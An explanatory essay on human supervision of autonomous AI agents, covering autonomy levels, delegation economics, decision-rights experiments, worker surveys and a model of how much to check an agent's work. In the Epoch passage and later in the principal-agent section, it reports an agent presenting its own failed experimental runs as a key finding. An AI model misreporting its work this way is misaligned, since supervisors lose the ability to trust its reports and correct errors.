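# Human roles in supervising autonomous AI agent workflows: control, skill and dependence

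## From doing the work to supervising it

Supervising an AI agent means giving a task to an AI system that can act on its own, setting limits on what it may do, watching it, checking its work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This has become part of ordinary jobs in accounting, software and finance, usually without a new job title. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, cites a 2025 Stack Overflow poll in which 31% of developers used agents and a smaller follow-up in April 2026 in which 59% did. People have supervised machines in cockpits and power stations for much longer, and much of the research on agents starts from there. The recurring question is what happens to people's control over their work, and their ability to do it, once most of the job is directing and checking.

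Ong Zhi Chuan is a senior manager in assurance (auditing) at the accounting firm EY in Singapore. He reviews the working papers in which his staff record their analysis, and with a few clicks he now has AI agents analyse those papers while he does other work. In CNA's *More Singapore workers managing bots as firms ramp up AI use*, he says the run takes about three minutes, compared with about two hours for a detailed review by hand. The time he saves also depends on how long he needs to decide whether the analysis is right, which the three minutes don't include. People at EY still make the final call. Lee Wei Hock, the firm's head of assurance in Singapore, describes the tolerance for errors from AI hallucination (false output that looks sound) as "almost non-existent".

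Ong was already a supervisor before agents arrived, and he has handed over part of the checking. The change is greater for people whose job was to make the product. Sinda Khenine, a software engineer at Electrolux, took up engineering because she wanted to build. She now picks the models, gives them context and rules, checks their work and combines the output of several agents into a product, according to Entrepreneur's *Workers Are Managing AI Bots — Without Getting Manager Pay*. She describes a loop of watching progress, reading results and deciding whether to run the job again. Khenine also manages people, and finds that agents can be more demanding.

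### What an agent is, and how it differs from a chatbot

Researchers have no agreed definition of an AI agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026) note in *Defining AI Agents* that computer scientists have used the word "agent" in different ways since the 1970s, and that leading companies still emphasize different things. OpenAI's definition emphasizes completing tasks independently for the user, while Anthropic's emphasizes a language model that directs its own process and tool use. Both fit a working definition of an AI agent as an AI system that receives a goal, plans the steps and carries them out with tools such as files, browsers and code. An agent workflow is a sequence of work steps in which one or more agents perform most of the steps and people take part at some points.

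A chatbot returns text, and nothing happens until the person who asked for it acts. An agent told to reconcile two accounts may open the files, write and run a script, change a spreadsheet and email a colleague before anyone looks. Its supervisor therefore has to check both the result and the actions that led to it. Wu and colleagues point out that a command can delete data and a file read can expose secrets without leaving any trace in the finished code. Not knowing how far an agent will go is also a burden. Lassiter and Bent describe a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some users hesitated to give an instruction because they could not tell how much the agent would do with it, and some misunderstood when they had to take over.

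Delegation means handing over a task, and often some of the choices in it, while staying answerable for the result. EY answers to its regulators for an audit whether a person or an AI agent read the working papers, so someone at EY still needs to check the agent's work.

### How much is left to correct

The amount of supervision a task needs depends on how often the agent gets it wrong, which has changed quickly. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, data analysis and web development. Human evaluators compare each result with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects where they judge the AI's work at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index launched in October 2025 and 16.1% by July 2026, according to Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research. In November 2026, Anthropic's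 *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for that model, about twice the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 (21.3%) and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (20.8%).

More than half the projects still fall below the professional's standard, and the failures are not always obvious. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows a bathroom design by an earlier model, GPT-5.5. The picture looks good, but an image generator made it, and the 3D model it should have depicted was untextured and malformed. A client who looked only at the picture might well have paid for it.

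Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, tested agents on its own staff's work and got less encouraging results than the freelance figures suggest. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) had reported scores for an earlier set of models in October, when the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse on open-ended work that takes judgment. Asked for a graphic and given many examples of Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 crammed in too much information for a reader to follow, while an Epoch designer drew a clean, simple chart.

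The 65% is the share of items on a grading sheet that the work satisfied. Hong and colleagues explain that this still means a failed task, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work had a person submitted it. In one of their examples, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on their text output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures as a key finding about what those models can do. Someone who reads only the conclusion would take this for a real finding, and a supervisor would need to know how such experiments go wrong to suspect the setup.

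Agents now do some tasks well enough to take them over, at least in part. Epoch dropped basic chart-making from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right in one try, and the group now partly automates that step. Agents' success also varies by task inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. By kind of work, the rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. A supervisor who has seen an agent monitor training runs well therefore has little evidence about whether to trust its serving code.

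The Epoch test and the Remote Labor Index both score agents that work alone. The scores show how much a supervisor would have left to fix, but they don't directly measure how long the fixes take or how good the work is afterward.

### Levels of autonomy

An agent's autonomy level is how much it may do before a person must decide, approve or check. The best-known scale comes from a 1978 study of remotely operated underwater vehicles, in which the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out ten ways for a person and a computer to share a decision. In the version usually cited, the computer offers no help at level 1. It lists the options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3 and recommends one at level 4. At level 5 it acts on its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. From level 7 up it acts before telling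 the person. It always reports afterwards at level 7, only if asked at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person altogether. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' agents by risk, places the autonomy levels later developed for self-driving cars in the same tradition.

The ladder describes one decision, but an agent that prepares a long document makes hundreds, so it matters which of them reach a person and in what form. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) bases its scale on the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without the user, and treats this as a choice separate from the agent's capability. A simple agent that runs calculations in the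 background all day, unwatched, therefore has more autonomy than a very capable one that must consult someone before each action.

Suppose an analyst prepares a company's monthly financial report by pulling the figures from the ledger, reconciling them with the bank statements, comparing them with the budget, explaining the differences and sending the result to the directors. This month the ledger contains a large legal settlement. Somebody has to decide whether to show it as a one-off cost or among the running costs, and that choice determines whether the month looks good.

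As an operator, the analyst plans and does the work, and the agent helps on request with a formula or a summary. The analyst finds the settlement while going through the ledger and has to think about it then. As a collaborator, the analyst edits a plan the agent drafted and splits the steps, perhaps giving the agent the reconciliation and keeping the explanations. Both write in a shared document, and the analyst can take over any step at any time. Whether the analyst or the agent finds the settlement depends on how they split the steps.

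As a consultant, the analyst leaves the agent to plan and write the whole report and answers the questions it comes back with. The analyst can comment, pause the agent or ask for changes, but may be unable to take over or edit directly. A well-designed agent asks how to treat the settlement; otherwise the analyst has to spot it in the draft. As an approver, the analyst lists in advance the actions that need a sign-off, such as logging in to the bank or sending the report. The agent classes the settlement as a one-off, writes the commentary to match, and asks only whether it may send the report. As an observer, the analyst gets the finished report, a log of what the agent did and an emergency off-switch.

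The agent could be the same in all five cases, but when the directors start asking questions, the analyst knows more about the month in some cases than in others.

Feng and colleagues recommend the operator's role for high-stakes work that needs expertise and for people who are building a skill. They think the approver's role suits jobs with many small decisions where mistakes do little harm. They don't argue that less agent autonomy is always better, and they accept that a person's involvement can make the result worse, for instance when the information is too complex for the person to follow. They worry about rubber-stamping, because approvers who have disengaged approve with less care.

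The roles can be hard to tell apart in practice. When Wu and colleagues tried them out on developers in a pilot of their survey, participants found the options hard to interpret, so the researchers used a five-point scale from close supervision to independent work instead. A single job can also be at several levels at once. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) separates the authority to carry out a task from the authority to break it into parts, to start it, and to change how people and agents work together. A finance agent that begins a monthly report by itself has the authority to start, even if it asks permission for everything after that. These scales all describe what the system permits, whereas the newer Human Agency Scale grades how much human involvement a task calls for.

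### Control, skill and dependence

Control over an agent requires the power to direct, change and stop what it does, and enough knowledge of what it is doing to use that power sensibly. The approver in the example can refuse to send the report but has little basis for doing so. Skill is the ability to do the task and to recognise when someone or something else has done it badly. Skill decay is the loss of an ability through lack of practice. Skill formation is the acquiring of an ability, usually through practice with feedback. A junior analyst who starts work once the agent is in use may never develop the skill.

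Reliance means using an agent for a task that one could still do without it. Dependence means being unable to do or check the task without the agent, or being able to only with great difficulty. From outside, the two look the same as long as the agent is available. When it isn't, an analyst who relies on it can still write their report in two long days, but an analyst who depends on it can't produce one. Anthropic's list of announcements includes an apology to customers because Claude Fable 5 was unavailable, and a later notice that access was back. An organisation's fallback capacity is the people, skills and procedures that would let it keep working during such a gap.

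Control, skill and dependence affect one another over time. Suppose a monthly report takes an analyst twelve hours by hand, but with an agent it takes half an hour of instructions and three hours of checking. The figures are invented, but the pattern is common. Delegation saves eight and a half hours this month, but the checking is useful only because the analyst has reconciled accounts many times and knows where errors tend to occur. After a year of checking without reconciling, that knowledge may have faded, and the analyst then either needs longer to check or checks less well. Checking less well is more dangerous because it looks like a saving. Lisanne Bainbridge described a version of this problem for plant operators in "Ironies of Automation" (1983).

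In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of developers agreed that agents reduce their workload. Yet half of all respondents both agreed with this and rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Understanding and reviewing code they had not written ranked as the most demanding. And 51% said they choose to work without an agent when they want to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. These are self-reports from volunteers, so they show that concern about skill is common among developers who use agents, but not that anyone's skill has declined.

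Dependence is sometimes sensible. Few accountants could close a large company's books on paper, and employers don't mind. But an accountant doesn't have to catch a spreadsheet's arithmetic mistakes, whereas Ong has to be able to tell when the three minutes of analysis in front of him is wrong.

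## Why people keep control, and which work they hand over

Ong can reject the analysis his AI agents send him, but whether he controls the result depends on how much he knows about the working papers himself. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss who can overrule a subordinate but knows far less will usually accept the subordinate's proposal for fear of picking something worse, which gives the subordinate real authority without any formal right. Top executives often accept their divisions' projects for this reason.

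### What a boss gains and loses by delegating

Economists call the person who hands over a task the principal and the person who takes it on the agent. This section calls them the boss and the subordinate to avoid confusion with AI agents. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the two choose one of several projects, which look identical until somebody investigates. One project is best for the boss and earns her a profit *B*. One is best for the subordinate and gives him a private benefit *b*, such as an easier job, a perk, a useful skill or a better reputation. Their interests partly overlap, so she gets on average a fraction α of *B* when his favourite goes ahead, and he gets on average a fraction β of *b* when hers does.

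Each of them then decides how hard to investigate. The boss learns what every project is worth with probability *E*, the subordinate with probability *e*, and raising either probability takes effort. If the boss has kept formal authority and learns the payoffs, she picks her favourite. If she learns nothing and he is informed, he proposes his favourite and she accepts it. Her expected payoff is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − the cost of her investigating.

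When a manager keeps formal authority, her subordinate's search matters only if she has found nothing, so the more she searches, the less he gains from extra effort. If she hands over formal authority, he picks his favourite option whenever his search succeeds, and she can't overrule him. He therefore searches harder, which Aghion and Tirole call initiative. She searches less, because what she knows now matters only when he has found nothing.

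Some invented numbers show how close the choice can be. Suppose each favourite is worth 100, and investigating costs the boss 60*E*² and the subordinate 75*e*². Solving for the effort each would choose gives these results:

| Overlap of interests (α and β) | Formal authority | Boss informed | Subordinate informed | Boss's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Boss keeps it | 75% | 17% | 44 |
| 60% | Boss hands it over | 42% | 50% | 40 |
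| 80% | Boss keeps it | 70% | 20% | 45 |
| 80% | Boss hands it over | 50% | 40% | 47 |

Handing over authority makes the subordinate much better informed in both cases. It pays only when his interests are close enough to hers.

A boss can also lose real authority while keeping every formal right. She learns less about each project when she has many subordinates, and she checks quickly or not at all when a deadline is short. Aghion and Tirole also describe an arrangement in which the subordinate starts without approval and the boss can stop the project later, but stopping it causes a loss. She then steps in only when she expects a bigger loss from letting it continue. The observer with an emergency off-switch is in much the same position, and probably wouldn't stop an agent for putting a legal settlement in the wrong category.

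### When the subordinate is an AI agent

The argument about initiative mostly doesn't apply to AI agents. An employee who expects his boss to overrule him may stop looking for information. An AI agent isn't discouraged in this way, so its *e* stays roughly the same whoever holds the right to decide. With *e* fixed, keeping formal authority raises the boss's payoff by *Ee*(1 − α)*B* compared with giving it up, and this difference can't be negative. The right to overrule matters only when both sides are informed and disagree, and then it helps her. Approvals do take time, and an agent that stops to ask at every step gets less done, but she can require fewer approvals and still keep the right to refuse.

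The same change removes the model's reason for overloading supervisors. Aghion and Tirole show that it is always best to give a boss somewhat more subordinates than she can properly oversee, because her lack of time assures them that she won't interfere, which encourages initiative. An AI agent doesn't need that assurance. A firm may still overload its supervisors to save on wages, but it gets no extra initiative in return.

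The drift of real authority carries over in full. The boss investigates until the value to her of a better chance of being informed, (1 − α*e*)*B*, no longer justifies the effort. This value falls as the subordinate becomes more capable or better aligned. In the invented example, if an AI agent finds the answer 90% of the time and the overlap is 95%, the boss now learns the payoffs for herself only 12% of the time, and the agent's proposal goes through in 79% of cases. She keeps all her rights, and her payoff nearly doubles to 86.

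This is a good trade as long as the overlap really is 95%. In the model, the boss knows α, whereas someone supervising an AI agent has to estimate it from the work she has managed to check. The model also treats how hard it is to investigate as fixed, so it leaves out the possibility that she gets worse at checking because she rarely does the work.

The meaning of α is less obvious for an AI agent, which doesn't want perks or a promotion. But its training may have rewarded work that looks finished, and the company that sells it may have tuned it to serve its own business. In the Epoch experiment, GPT-6 Astra presented its own failed runs as a key finding, which shows how a proposal can do more to make the work look successful than to help the person who asked for it. This can happen even if the agent has nothing like a private interest, and the effect on the supervisor is similar.

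Aghion and Tirole's results on pay do not carry over to AI agents. In their model, a large enough bonus makes the subordinate recommend the boss's favourite project. It also gives the subordinate more real authority, because the boss has less reason to check. A supervisor can't offer an AI agent a bonus or threaten to fire it, but she can choose a different AI model, write better instructions and limit what the agent may do. Aghion and Tirole mention the human equivalents in a footnote: recruiting, training, and rules that restrict what subordinates may do.

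### Paying to stay in charge

In the model, people want authority only for what it gets them. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, tested whether people also want it for its own sake. Each principal in their experiment could keep a decision right or pass it to another participant. Whoever held the right chose a project and how much costly effort to put in. More effort raised the chance of success. Each principal named the lowest effort from the other participant at which she would give up the right. At that effort level, keeping and delegating the right should be equally attractive to her.

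In the second part, the same people put a cash value on the same two gambles, now with no decision right attached to either. Someone who cares only about money should value them equally. On average, participants valued the gamble that came from delegating about 17% more, so they had demanded a premium for letting someone else decide. Bartling and colleagues found that a large majority of participants valued decision rights beyond their practical benefit.

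The 17% premium doesn't transfer directly to AI agents. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) describes a follow-up in France and Japan designed to separate three possible sources of the premium: dislike of being subject to another person's decision, desire for power over another person's payoff, and desire to carry out one's own choice. The first two involve another person, so if much of the premium comes from them, people might hand a decision to software more easily than to a colleague. If it comes mainly from the third, people should resist handing a decision to an AI agent about as much as to a colleague.

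People trusted an algorithm more when they kept some say in the final decision, according to 2018 work by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues cited in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025). In the 2025 experiment, participants set prices in a market. Some may override the algorithm's price, while others must accept it if they use the algorithm at all. The researchers predicted that more people would use the algorithm when they could override it. They also pointed out that overriding loses money in this market, so the option to override could attract users but reduce what they earn.

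*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) found signs of the same conflict in a negotiation experiment. In groups of three, 243 people traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player, and kept whatever value they gained. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and could ignore the help on any turn. The last column of the table shows the change in the group's total gain compared with groups that had no AI, as a share of the maximum possible gain.

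| Help on offer | Who does what | Players who would choose it again | Change in group gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | AI recommends a move, player decides | 44% | +0.006 |
| Coach | Player drafts a move, AI comments | 15% | +0.026 |
| Delegate | AI makes the move, player can't veto it | 19% | +0.084 |

The remaining 21% wanted no AI. The most popular kind of help made almost no difference, but groups with the delegate did considerably better than groups without AI, which reached 0.537 of the possible gain.

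The evidence for this mismatch is weaker than it looks. The delegate's advantage had a p-value of 0.033, which rose to 0.10 after Zhu and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. The groups without AI also came from an earlier study. Players had only 60 seconds to make an offer, and the model took more than ten seconds to respond. This left players little time to weigh its advice in the advisor and coach games, whereas the delegate acted for them.

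Zhu and colleagues think that players filtered out the good advice. People using the advisor or coach often changed or ignored the model's suggestions and went back to cautious, even-handed swaps. But accepted trades that began with the advisor's help created nearly as much value (3.20 on average) as the delegate's trades (3.29), which slightly weakens this explanation. Much of the difference between the games came from offers that people made by hand, which were better in the delegate games. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the agents improving the trades on offer to everyone, which is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it separately.

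The experimenters deliberately did not tell players that the AI was better at the game. A player who chose the advisor may therefore have enjoyed being in charge, or may have reasonably thought a person would do better than a chatbot, and the choice alone doesn't show which. One player liked the advisor because "I still have full control", while another wanted no AI because they trusted their own decisions more.

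### Outcomes, blame and enjoyment

The analyst may keep the decision about the legal settlement because she expects the agent to get it wrong. Or she may think the agent will probably get it right, but know that the directors will blame her if it doesn't. She may also just like working it out herself.

People may keep control of a task because they worry about errors, fear blame or enjoy the work, and a better agent affects each motive differently. It should make someone who worries about errors more willing to hand over the task. It helps someone who fears blame only by making mistakes rarer, because she still has to answer for those that get through. Someone who enjoys the work loses something by handing it over, even to a perfect agent. A right to approve the agent's work may satisfy someone who worries about errors, provided she can judge that work. It does nothing for someone who enjoys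 doing the task, and it can make matters worse for someone who fears blame, because her name is now on the agent's work.

In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) studied similar motives among 448 professional developers at Microsoft. The developers described in their own words where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle. Three AI models sorted 1,535 of these answers, each about a particular task, onto a five-level scale. Two researchers re-coded the answers of 67 developers and agreed closely with the models.

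Choudhuri and colleagues recorded the highest level of AI involvement, from 1 to 5, that each developer would tolerate for the task. At level 1 AI has no role, and at level 2 it makes suggestions while the developer does the work. At level 3 AI does the work, but nothing takes effect until the developer approves it. At level 4 it goes ahead unless the developer vetoes, and at level 5 it acts on its own. In 74% of the answers the highest level was 3 or lower, so the developer did not want AI work to take effect without their approval. The highest level was 4 in 10% of the answers and 5 in 16%.

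The developers also rated how important and demanding each task was, how much they identified with it and enjoyed it, and how accountable they felt for it. For each standard deviation of extra accountability, the odds of accepting AI that produces the work itself fell by 18%. One developer would accept only suggestions from AI in code review because "marking my approval puts my name on it". Identifying more with a task cut the odds of accepting optional approval by 22%, while more demanding tasks raised them by 20%.

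This is some evidence for the blame motive, though feeling accountable isn't quite the same as fearing blame. A conscientious developer with a forgiving manager could give the same answers. The estimates for accountability are also close at the two points, so its effect may not be confined to the first.

These ratings and everything else Choudhuri and colleagues measured, including the type of task and the developer's experience, explained about 7% of the variation in how much autonomy developers would accept. The statistical model explained 49% once it also allowed each developer a general leaning for or against autonomy. Two developers with the same task and the same sense of responsibility for it may therefore accept quite different levels of autonomy.

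Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked similar questions about both work and life outside it. Between April and July 2026 they surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. Each person saw nine scenarios from a set of 45, one from each of nine areas of life, and rated how much of the task they would want an AI system to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it).

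Respondents' trust in the AI agent had the strongest link to how much automation they wanted. Each extra point of trust, on a five-point scale, went with wanting 0.47 points more automation, while each extra point of worry that life would become less fulfilling went with wanting 0.08 points less. This suggests that expected results matter more than enjoyment, but the comparison is biased toward trust, because people who have just said they want an agent to do a task are likely to say they trust it to do so. Respondents did not rate how much they feared blame.

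The result for enjoyment is small but recurs across surveys, as identity in the Microsoft survey, as fulfilment in Wheeler and colleagues' survey, and again in the largest survey of what workers want from agents.

### The tasks workers would give away

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) presents WORKBank, a database built from a survey of 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. It covers 844 computer-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, such as analysing credit data to judge the risk of a loan. Workers rated only tasks they knew. After thinking about how much they enjoyed each task and whether they feared for their jobs, they rated how much they would want an AI system to do the task if it could do so completely, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely).

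Workers' average rating of how much they wanted a task automated was above the midpoint for 46.1% of tasks. Only 7% of tasks averaged 4 or more, and 6% averaged 2 or less. Workers who were at least moderately keen most often said that automation would free up time for more valuable work (69%), and nearly half said that the work was repetitive. Workers were less keen to hand over tasks they enjoyed (a correlation of −0.28) or tasks where they feared losing their jobs (−0.22). In arts, design and media, only 17% of tasks averaged above the midpoint, and several of those workers wanted help organising their work but not creating it.

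Shao and colleagues also introduced the Human Agency Scale, which grades tasks by how much a person needs to be involved:

- H1: the agent handles the task entirely on its own.
- H2: the agent needs minimal human input for the best result.
- H3: the agent and the person are equal partners and do better together than either alone.
- H4: the agent needs human input to complete the task successfully.
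- H5: the agent can't function without continuous human involvement.

Higher levels aren't meant to be better. H3 was the most common choice among workers in 47 of the 104 occupations. A panel of 52 AI experts rated the same tasks and chose the same level as the workers for only 27% of them. Workers chose a higher level than the experts for 47.5% of the tasks.

Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that workers want more agency than the technology requires. The wording of the question leaves room for doubt, because workers were asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". A worker who would happily hand over the task, but expected the agent to do it badly, would also choose a high level. Some of the gap is probably a disagreement between workers and experts about what agents can do. The experts also disagreed among themselves, with an agreement score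 of about 0.5, where 1 is perfect.

Shao and colleagues sorted tasks into four zones by combining workers' wishes with experts' view of what agents could do. The "green light" zone holds tasks that workers want to hand over and agents can do, and the "red light" zone holds tasks that agents can do but workers want to keep. The "R&D opportunity" zone holds tasks that workers would like to hand over but agents can't yet do, and the rest are "low priority". What workers wanted and what agents could do were only weakly correlated (0.17). Start-ups didn't follow workers' wishes closely, and when the researchers matched companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator to tasks, 41% of the matches were in the red light and low priority zones.

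The experts' half of this map is now badly out of date, because Remote Labor Index scores rose steeply after the experts gave their ratings. Agents can presumably now do many of the tasks that the experts marked as out of reach. As agents become able to do more tasks, those in the R&D zone move to the green zone and low-priority tasks move to the red zone. If agents could eventually do nearly everything on the list, only the workers' wishes would separate the zones.

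The two 2026 surveys show roughly where people want to keep control. Microsoft's developers were most willing to give AI autonomy over testing, security scans and similar checks, and typically accepted AI-produced code if they could approve it. For planning and design, they wanted only suggestions. They were least willing to give AI autonomy over mentoring, learning and communication, where the odds of accepting a higher level of autonomy were a third of those for ordinary development work. Several developers ruled out AI for mentoring, although many welcomed help with drafting messages.

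In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, people wanted the most automation for travel (an average of 2.40 on a scale from 0 to 4) and communication (2.37). Work averaged 1.96, and mental health was lowest at 1.51. But people would pay the most for an AI service for work, with a median of 15 dollars for one-off use. This suggests that people can want a lot of help at work without wanting to hand over the whole task.

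Wheeler and colleagues describe the typical wish as "bounded autonomy", in which the agent does much of the work and the person keeps some involvement or the final say. The written answers are better evidence that people want the agent to do much of the work than that they want to stay involved or have the final say. In two-thirds of the answers, people asked for help or collaboration, in almost half they asked the agent to carry out the task, and in a quarter they asked for both. Only 8.8% of the answers explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override. Some of the other respondents may have taken that right for granted, but an agent's designer can't tell from these answers.

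### Preferences change, and employers have their own

People with more experience of AI are more willing to delegate. In the Microsoft survey, people with more AI experience or a higher tolerance for risk accepted more AI autonomy, while years of building software made no clear difference. Wheeler and colleagues found that people who had already used AI for a particular task wanted more of it automated. Both surveys measured attitudes only once, so they can't show whether using AI makes people more willing to delegate or whether willing people use it more. If using AI does make people more willing, the 2025 answers in WORKBank probably understate what workers would accept now.

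Workers' stated wishes can also be a poor guide to their behaviour. The ten occupations in WORKBank with the strongest desire for automation accounted for 1.26% of use of Anthropic's chatbot Claude in December 2024 and January 2025. Those workers may have lacked access to a useful tool, or their employers may not have allowed one. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that some respondents may also have held back in their answers because they worried about their jobs or about surveillance.

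An employer weighs the same choice differently. The worker who supervises an AI agent is also a subordinate, and by handing work over she may lose enjoyment, practice and the chance to show what she can do. These losses fit Aghion and Tirole's concept of private benefits. Half of the developers in Wu and colleagues' study said they sometimes put the agent aside to learn, which protects a benefit of this kind. This loss affects the employer only if the worker asks for more pay, works with less care or leaves. The theory suggests that employers should let workers decide when a decision is important to the worker and costs the firm little. That does not cover an enjoyable task that an agent can do at a fraction of the cost.

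The surveys of workers can't measure this gap because nobody asked the managers who buy and set up the agents about the same tasks. Interviews show what workers experience when the employer has already decided. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 US workers in healthcare, finance and management about AI systems at their workplaces. Most of these systems read scans, approved loans or scheduled shifts, which are narrower uses than those of today's agents. Sixteen people are too few to show how common these experiences are.

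Doctors in the study still made the decisions and were responsible for them. They wanted the system to warn them when it might be unreliable, for instance because of the quality of a scan, and experienced doctors wanted shorter explanations than trainees did. In banking, the system now approved or refused each loan, and the banker had to explain the result to the customer, often without knowing the reason. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," one said. Some bankers had customers who had gone bankrupt after a medical emergency or a natural disaster, but the bankers had little means of getting the system to take that into account.

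Lee and colleagues call this an accountability–authority asymmetry, in which the worker answers for a result that the system decided. The worker is in a worse position than Aghion and Tirole's poorly informed boss, who could overrule a proposal if she took the trouble to learn about it. A banker who learns why the loan should go through may still be unable to change the decision.

People can also keep the formal right to decide while that right becomes harder to use. At one restaurant chain, someone came in each week to check that staff were following the scheduling system. A recruiting director could accept the AI's recommendation without explanation and could still depart from it, but said that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending".

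## When checking an agent's work is worth the cost

A supervisor gains little by checking work she can't reject, as when a banker reviews a loan refusal he can't overturn. If she can reject an agent's work, she has to decide how much time to spend on verification, or finding out whether an output or action is right. Thorough checking can use up the hours that delegation saved, but a quick look can miss a serious mistake. Supervisors also rarely bear the full consequences of a mistake, so they may sensibly stop checking earlier than their employers would like.

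### Choosing how much to check

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this problem for one worker and one task. The worker chooses the probability *d* of handing the task to an AI system and how much effort *s*, from 0 to 1, to put into checking the result. If she finds an error, she redoes the task herself.

The task can succeed in three ways: she does it and gets it right, the AI gets it right, or the AI gets it wrong and she catches the error and then gets it right. Suppose she succeeds with probability *w*, the AI succeeds with probability *a*, and her checking catches a share φ of the AI's errors. The chance of success is

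(1 − *d*)*w* + *d*[*a* + (1 − *a*)φ*w*].

The costs follow the same steps. Doing the task by hand costs her *C* and checking costs her *V*. If the AI's own work costs nothing, her expected cost is

(1 − *d*)*C* + *d*[*V* + (1 − *a*)φ*C*],

where the last term is the cost of redoing the tasks in which she found an error. More effort catches more errors, but each extra bit of effort catches fewer than the one before. In the main example of Huang and colleagues, φ = 1 − 1/(1 + 2*ks*), where *k* measures how good she is at checking, and the cost of checking *V* is simply *s*.

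In that example she gets the task right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. She gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure. Her employer gains 14 or loses 12, and bears 30% of her costs. Suppose doing the task by hand costs her 2.5, an efficiency of 0.5 on the paper's scale. Working by hand then gives her 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 2.5 = 2.0. Handing the task over without checking gives her 0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6 = 3.1. She is better off by 1.1, but the error rate rises from 25% to 35%.

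Whether she also checks depends on *k*. The AI errs 35% of the time, and each error she finds gives her a 75% chance of turning a failure into a success by redoing the task, at a cost of 2.5. Catching every error would therefore be worth 0.35 × (14 × 0.75 − 2.5) = 2.8 to her. The first bit of effort catches errors at a rate of 2*k*. With *k* = 0.15, that effort returns 2.8 × 0.3 = 0.84 for every 1 it costs, so she doesn't start. With *k* = 1, it returns 5.6, and she keeps checking until the return falls to 1, at an effort of 0.68. The table gives results for these two workers and one in between, all with the same cost of working by hand. The last two columns compare each case with doing the task by hand.

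| Worker's choice | Checking effort | AI errors caught | Chance of success | Change for worker | Change for employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works by hand | – | – | 75% | – | – |
| Delegates, *k* = 0.15 | 0 | 0% | 65% | +1.1 | −1.85 |
| Delegates, *k* = 0.3 | 0.49 | 23% | 71% | +1.2 | −0.5 |
| Delegates, *k* = 1 | 0.68 | 58% | 80% | +2.0 | +1.7 |

All three workers benefit from delegating, but the employer gains only when the best checker does it. The worker with *k* = 0.15 knows exactly how often the AI is wrong and still does best for himself by skipping the check, so employers can end up with unchecked work even when nobody has automation bias (the tendency to follow an automated system against other evidence). Even at full effort, he would catch 23% of the errors, and his employer would still be worse off than if he had worked by hand.

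### Sudden switches

The worker's payoff is linear in *d*, the share of work she delegates. If delegating a little benefits her, delegating everything benefits her more, so she delegates all of the work or none of it. A small change in her circumstances can therefore switch her from one to the other.

For the weak checker with *k* = 0.15, delegating without checking gives a success rate of 65%, compared with 75% when he works by hand. That loss is worth 14 × 0.10 = 1.4, so he does the task himself if working by hand costs him slightly less than 1.4 and delegates all of it if the cost is slightly higher. His manager would therefore see quite different work from two nearly identical employees whose costs fall on either side of 1.4.

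There is a similar switch between manual work and checked delegation. If the cost of working by hand is 1.0, a worker does so until her checking ability reaches about 0.35. She then delegates everything and checks with an effort of about 0.75. She catches only 35% of the AI's errors, and success falls from 75% to 74%, so a slight improvement in her checking ability leaves her employer slightly worse off. The switch between unchecked and checked delegation is gradual in the main example, where effort grows from zero as *k* passes 0.18. Huang and colleagues show that this switch also becomes a jump if a quick glance catches almost nothing and only serious checking is worthwhile.

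A more accurate AI can also make the results worse. Suppose the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%. A worker with *k* = 0.1, whose cost of working by hand is 1.0, used to do the task himself because the AI was too unreliable. Now he delegates without checking, and the success rate on the task falls from 75% to 70%.

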